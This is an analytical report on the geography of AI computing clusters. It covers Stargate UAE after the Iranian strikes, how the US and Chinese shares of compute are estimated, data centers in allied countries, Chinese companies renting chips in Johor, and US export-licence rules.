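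G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was "progressing as planned" and that the details were under continuous review to meet security and resilience standards. This is compatible with most of Reuters' report. Two sources said that Stargate UAE would go ahead at the original site with some added protection, and that the changes would mostly affect the campus's other 4 GW. OpenAI said it was making good progress. Reuters couldn't find out how close the Emirates were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule.

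Splitting up the campus would remove one of the Gulf's selling points, the chance to put several gigawatts in one place. The loss for training may be small, because the mountains are only about 200 km from Abu Dhabi and a signal would cross that distance in about a millisecond, much less than the delay in Epoch's two-campus example. But each site would need its own power, guards and air defenses.

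The added time could matter more than the added cost. A campus that needs bunkers and interceptors could easily take six months longer to build. In the Carnegie Endowment researchers' model, that delay and the higher costs are together enough to make the United States the better location. So far, though, the war seems to have delayed construction very little. Al-Eqtisadiah's sources said that state-backed companies took steps to protect their workers at the height of the fighting and kept building, and an executive told El Colombiano that work "never stopped". The United States had an interruption of its own that year, when Texas stopped issuing data center permits for eight weeks.

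### Deals since the strikes

OpenAI and its Emirati partners were still signing agreements in November. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a partnership that the state oil company ADNOC, G42 and OpenAI announced on 2 November. ADNOC will use OpenAI's models to plan drilling, estimate the value of oil before extracting it, and coordinate production with sales. OpenAI's Sam Altman met Abu Dhabi's crown prince the same day, and Abu Dhabi investment firms made their own agreements with OpenAI on financial analysis and government services.

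These deals show that OpenAI still wants Emirati customers. They are weak evidence that the whole campus will go ahead, because selling software to an oil company puts very little at risk in a war. The chip shipments and continued construction are better evidence.

Amazon has stayed involved despite the damage to its data centers. Its chief technologist spoke at an industry conference in Abu Dhabi on 17 November, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). The government's head of cyber security, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, said there that data centers were "critical national infrastructure" and that operators should secure them as "sovereign assets", with protection extending to every vendor with remote access to their systems. This is sensible advice against hackers, but who controls remote access matters a great deal because American companies may need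 it to see what is happening at a site.

### Which dangers have occurred

There is no public record of anyone stealing model weights from a Gulf data center, or of a Gulf government seizing an American cluster. This is only weak reassurance, because the Emirates have had almost nothing to seize. The first chips for the campus arrived this year, and the first 200 MW was still unfinished in October. A theft could also have gone unnoticed, or the victim could have kept quiet, as OpenAI did after its 2023 breach. Commerce Department staff have warned of a weakness in G42's systems, which is a reason for concern, but they did not describe a theft.

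There is also no known case of a Gulf government threatening to cut off a cluster to get something from Washington. The Emirates pressed hard for chips during the war and got them, but they were asking for a reward for military help and didn't yet have a frontier cluster they could threaten to switch off. Most of the pressure over the campus has come from Washington, which made chip access conditional on investment in American sites and gave G42 its deadline.

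Iran came closest to the blackmail Aschenbrenner feared. In an April video, it used the cluster to threaten the United States and the Emirates, although it did not control the site. The attacks in March had made that threat credible.

An attack destroys chips without giving them to anyone, so it would help a rival less than theft or seizure would. The 250,000 H100-equivalents in the first phase are about 1.5 percent of the computing power that the Institute for Progress expects the United States to produce this year. By the earlier formula for converting computing power into time, losing them would shorten the American lead by two or three days at most. The attack would cost billions of dollars, and customers across the region could lose service for months, as Amazon's customers did. An attack in 2028 would be far more serious if OpenAI were training its next model there.

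The war therefore gives Aschenbrenner's siting rule some support that he didn't foresee, because Iranian drones and missiles can hit Abu Dhabi but not Texas. This argument only applies to places within range of a hostile state, so it doesn't rule out Canada or Australia. The war also weakens one part of his case, at least for now. A government that has been fighting Iran alongside the United States, and that relies on American help to shoot down missiles, is in a poor position to seize an American cluster or offer it to China.

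G42's approval expires on 6 April 2027, which may be the first real test of how much pressure a host country can exert. The first phase should be running by then, so the Emirates would have a working cluster to bargain with if Washington insists on American ownership.

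## Where the world's AI clusters stand

Aschenbrenner would allow frontier clusters in the United States and close democratic allies, and he warns mainly about the Gulf. Researchers who count the world's AI chips find that about three-quarters of the computing capacity is in the United States and very little is in its allies. The largest known site outside the United States is in Malaysia, which is neither a US ally nor a Gulf state, and the site's main user is probably Chinese.

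### The American share

In a dataset of AI clusters compiled by Pilz and colleagues, the United States hosted about 75 percent of the computing performance in March 2025 and China about 15 percent. The United States had 850,000 H100-equivalents, China 110,000 and the European Union 50,000. But Pilz and colleagues estimate that the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, with about half of Meta's and none of Apple's, so a single new entry can shift the shares. They trust the national split because it agreed with other data. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese totals in Epoch AI's cluster data as lower bounds because little information comes out of China.

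Another way to locate AI computing power is to track the chips. Using customs records and Chinese production data, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), the method works because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so most of them have to leave through one customs office.

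The American share has been growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, gives Epoch's figures as 60 to 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 percent of the chips by number over the whole period, but its chips were much weaker.

| Measure | United States | China | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
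| Performance of known clusters, March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% | Finds 10–20% of world capacity |
| Computing power supplied since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Smugglers avoid customs |
| Computing power supplied, first half of 2026 | 78% | about 10% | Smugglers avoid customs |
| Number of data centers | 5,427 | 449 | Ignores size |

Smuggling matters more for China's share than for America's. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the customs figures include none of these chips, China's true share would be a few percentage points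 above 10 percent.

The number of data centers is the worst of these measures. Germany has 529 and Britain has 523, each more than China, although they have far less AI computing power. The numbers in the last row come from Stanford's AI Index, and La Nación's *Estos son los países que más albergan centros de datos* gives the German and British figures from the same source.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States had 50 percent of the world's computing power in 2025 and would have 80 percent by 2028 (IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028*). The 2028 figure is plausible, but the 2025 figure is well below what either method gives, so together they make the US lead seem to be growing much faster than it is.

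### Hosts, owners and users

A country's share of the world's AI chips depends on whether they are counted by location, owner or user. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The share located in the United States is similar, but the 71 percent includes chips these companies keep abroad and leaves out chips that other companies own in the United States. Epoch also finds that the leading AI developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so a large national share doesn't by itself mean that the country's best developers have a lot of chips.

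Clusters in the United States can also have foreign users. Epoch AI lists the Emirati company G42 alongside Anthropic as a user of Lake Mariner, an American site. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips, but it doesn't yet apply to data centers inside the United States. A Chinese company could therefore still rent chips in Virginia, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, though ChinaTalk expects Washington to clarify this.

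In June 2026, Epoch's list of large AI data centers included five sites outside the United States. The table gives the latest available figure for each.

| Site | Host country | Owner or operator | User | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nusajaya | Malaysia | DayOne | Not named, probably ByteDance | 584,000 |
| Stargate UAE | United Arab Emirates | G42 | OpenAI | 250,000 (projected for December 2026) |
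| Zhangbei | China | Alibaba | Alibaba | 130,000 |
| Batam | Indonesia | Oracle | Not named, probably Chinese | 84,000 |
| Sines | Portugal | Nscale | Microsoft | 32,000 |

Only Sines is in a country with a defense treaty with the United States. Epoch has since added more sites, including two in Malaysia. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) counts more than 60 sites on the July list and puts their share of the world's AI computing power at 27 percent, while Epoch itself estimates 46 percent. Epoch may have missed some allied clusters, but probably not frontier clusters.

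### What the allies have built

Phillips-Robins and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle, the Indiana campus that Anthropic uses. They put the European Union's share of world capacity at under 5 percent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives world capacity as 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the EU would have had at most about 855,000, roughly as many as New Carlisle has now. The comparison is plausible even if some European clusters are missing from public reports.

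Some of the best-known European projects have had setbacks. OpenAI has paused its Stargate project in Britain over energy costs and dropped the one in Norway. The project in Sines, Portugal, is still going ahead. Epoch projects that it will have 470,000 H100-equivalents by the end of September 2027, about as many as New Carlisle had in December 2025.

France has larger ambitions. The budget of its joint project with the Emirati fund MGX would pay for about a gigawatt at Epoch's price. The government has also identified twelve sites that already have land permits, and four near power stations that could connect to the grid almost immediately. Phillips-Robins and colleagues still expect the gigawatt-scale projects in France and Australia to match, at best, what the industry leaders built years earlier.

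The European Commission plans up to five "Gigafactories" with around 100,000 AI chips each. It received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, but a year later it hadn't issued its formal call for proposals and nobody had started building. Nvidia's B300 chip is about two and a half times as powerful as an H100. If all five sites used chips that powerful, together they would have about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, roughly as many as Colossus 2 alone.

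South Korea, Australia and Italy had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation in June. In South Korea, a big transmission line from the east coast to the capital, originally due in 2019, is eight years late. Japan, traditionally a supercomputing power, now plays only a marginal part in AI supercomputers, according to Pilz and colleagues. Tokyo has dropped out of the 20 largest markets for the big cloud companies' data centers (TechRadar's *Northern Virginia still leads global data center capacity*), and Dublin is the only European market left among the 20.

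Canada and India look better placed in principle. Canada has hydropower and builds nearly as fast as the United States, but no Canadian site was on Epoch's June list. India, a partner but not a formal ally, offers foreign data center operators a twenty-year tax holiday. This could be worth over half a billion dollars for a 100 MW site, but it doesn't make up for slow construction. The American company Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a 100 MW data center.

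### Johor

iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) attributes the growth of Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore, to cheap electricity and good connections to undersea cables. Johor's largest AI site, DayOne's Nusajaya, was fifth in the world in a Kiplinger ranking based on Epoch's data. Stargate Abilene has since overtaken Nusajaya, but Nusajaya still has more than twice the computing power that Epoch projected for the first phase of Stargate UAE.

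According to ChinaTalk, DayOne gets 69 percent of its revenue from one customer, which it describes only as a big technology firm with a popular short-video app. That customer is very likely ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Three sites in Johor, two of them run by DayOne, have about 94 percent of the overseas computing power that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

American companies have invested in Malaysia too. According to iG, Amazon and Oracle have each put in $6 billion, Microsoft and Google have each put in $2 billion, and Google's parent company announced another $15 billion in early November.

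Chinese companies went to Johor to use American chips they couldn't import. Quartz (2026) reports that since 2023 they have needed an American licence to buy advanced chips, even for subsidiaries abroad, but they could still rent them. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad make up about a fifth of China's computing power. The Institute for Progress put the share at 24 percent by the end of 2026, about three-quarters of it in Southeast Asia, and expected 31 percent a year later. These estimates are rough because neither the chips' owners nor the companies renting them publish much.

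Rented clusters are larger than most clusters of Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters supply a third of the computing power China can use to train its best models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Estimates of how far China is behind now need to include the clusters it rents in Malaysia.

Aschenbrenner's categories don't cover the danger in Johor, which is that a landlord rents American chips to China in an ordinary business deal. He worried that a Gulf government would steal or seize an American company's cluster. If the tenant in Johor is training its own models, the host has no American weights to steal. A ban on American frontier clusters in the Gulf would not prevent such a rental, and neither would a promise to build only in allied countries.

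Washington has tried to address this by restricting chip exports. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Morrison Foerster notes that buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are excluded if the exporter reports the shipments. Data centers that already rent to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or face limits on future exports, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia is cooperating to some degree, and its trade minister has said that data centers will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

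ChinaTalk says the rule could gain the United States six months. That estimate is reasonable if only hardware is counted. If China lost a third of its computing power, and its supply grew by slightly under 0.3 orders of magnitude a year as the Institute for Progress expects, it would need about seven months to recover. But if better algorithms raise total growth to one order of magnitude a year, China would make up the same loss in about two months.

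Even that assumes the rule works. It exempts computing power that companies use only for commercial recommendation systems, such as the one that picks videos for TikTok. ByteDance could claim that much of the computing power it uses in Johor is exempt, and an inspector would have difficulty checking the claim.

### What decides where companies build

Carnegie's financial model gives the clearest account of how companies choose where to build. For a 100 MW data center in the United States, opening a year late costs about $550 million over the project's life, doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, and losing state tax incentives costs $338 million. Chips and servers make up about 80 percent of the upfront cost and have similar prices everywhere, so cheap land and labor don't help much.

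How fast a country builds has little to do with whether it is an American ally. In the model, the Emirates build fastest and Germany, a NATO ally, builds slowest, at 42 months. Britain takes about 34 months. Build times differ more among American allies than between the United States and the Emirates.

Britain is a difficult case for the model, which treats energy as secondary, because OpenAI blamed energy costs there. Both can be right if the price difference is large. If the model's figures scale linearly, a site that paid three times the American power price would lose about $880 million, as much as if it had opened more than a year and a half late. Power prices may therefore rule out a few expensive countries while making little difference to the choice among the others.

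Capital for AI clusters moves easily between countries, but most of it belongs to American companies that already have customers, staff and sites at home. That probably explains much of the American share, along with quick permits in states such as Texas. Customers' data rules encourage companies to build small sites in many countries, allied or not. But these rules mostly affect the serving of finished models, so companies could build those sites without moving any frontier clusters.

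Chip licences come closest to tracking political relationships, but they don't follow treaties. Thailand, a treaty ally of the United States, now needs licences, while approved buyers in the Emirates, which is not a treaty ally, can import as many chips as they like. Before the November rule, The Information reported that it would cover Norway, a founding member of NATO, but The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) found no sign of Norway in accounts of the final version. The American exemption depends on the buyer's nationality, so Microsoft can ship chips to Johor more easily than a Malaysian company can.

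### A coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to lead an informal network of governments, which they call a democratic compute coalition. Members would speed up approvals for each other's investments, coordinate industrial policy on weak points such as critical minerals, research AI security together, and share standards for reporting incidents. At home, each government would focus on shortening the wait for power instead of subsidizing data centers.

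The strongest argument for this is that it would insure against trouble in the United States. If American projects took a year longer than they do now, the country would fall from second to fifth in the model, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Texas's eight-week pause on permits and the new governors' promises make such a delay plausible. Spreading construction over several countries could also make it less unpopular in each.

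The argument from electricity is weaker. The United States, its major allies and India together generate much more power than China, which generates 9,500 TWh a year. But China already has more power than it needs for its chips, and a spare gigawatt in Finland can't power a campus in Ohio, so it helps only if a company is willing to put chips in Finland.

The model is also more informative about ordinary data centers than about frontier clusters. A 100 MW site is less than a tenth the size of Colossus 2, and the researchers say it is no longer big enough for frontier training. A country that can connect 100 MW in two years may need much longer for 2 GW. Malaysia isn't among the ten countries in the model, so it can't show how allied sites would compete with Johor. The allies have almost no very large sites to offer American developers soon, whereas Abu Dhabi has one nearly ready.
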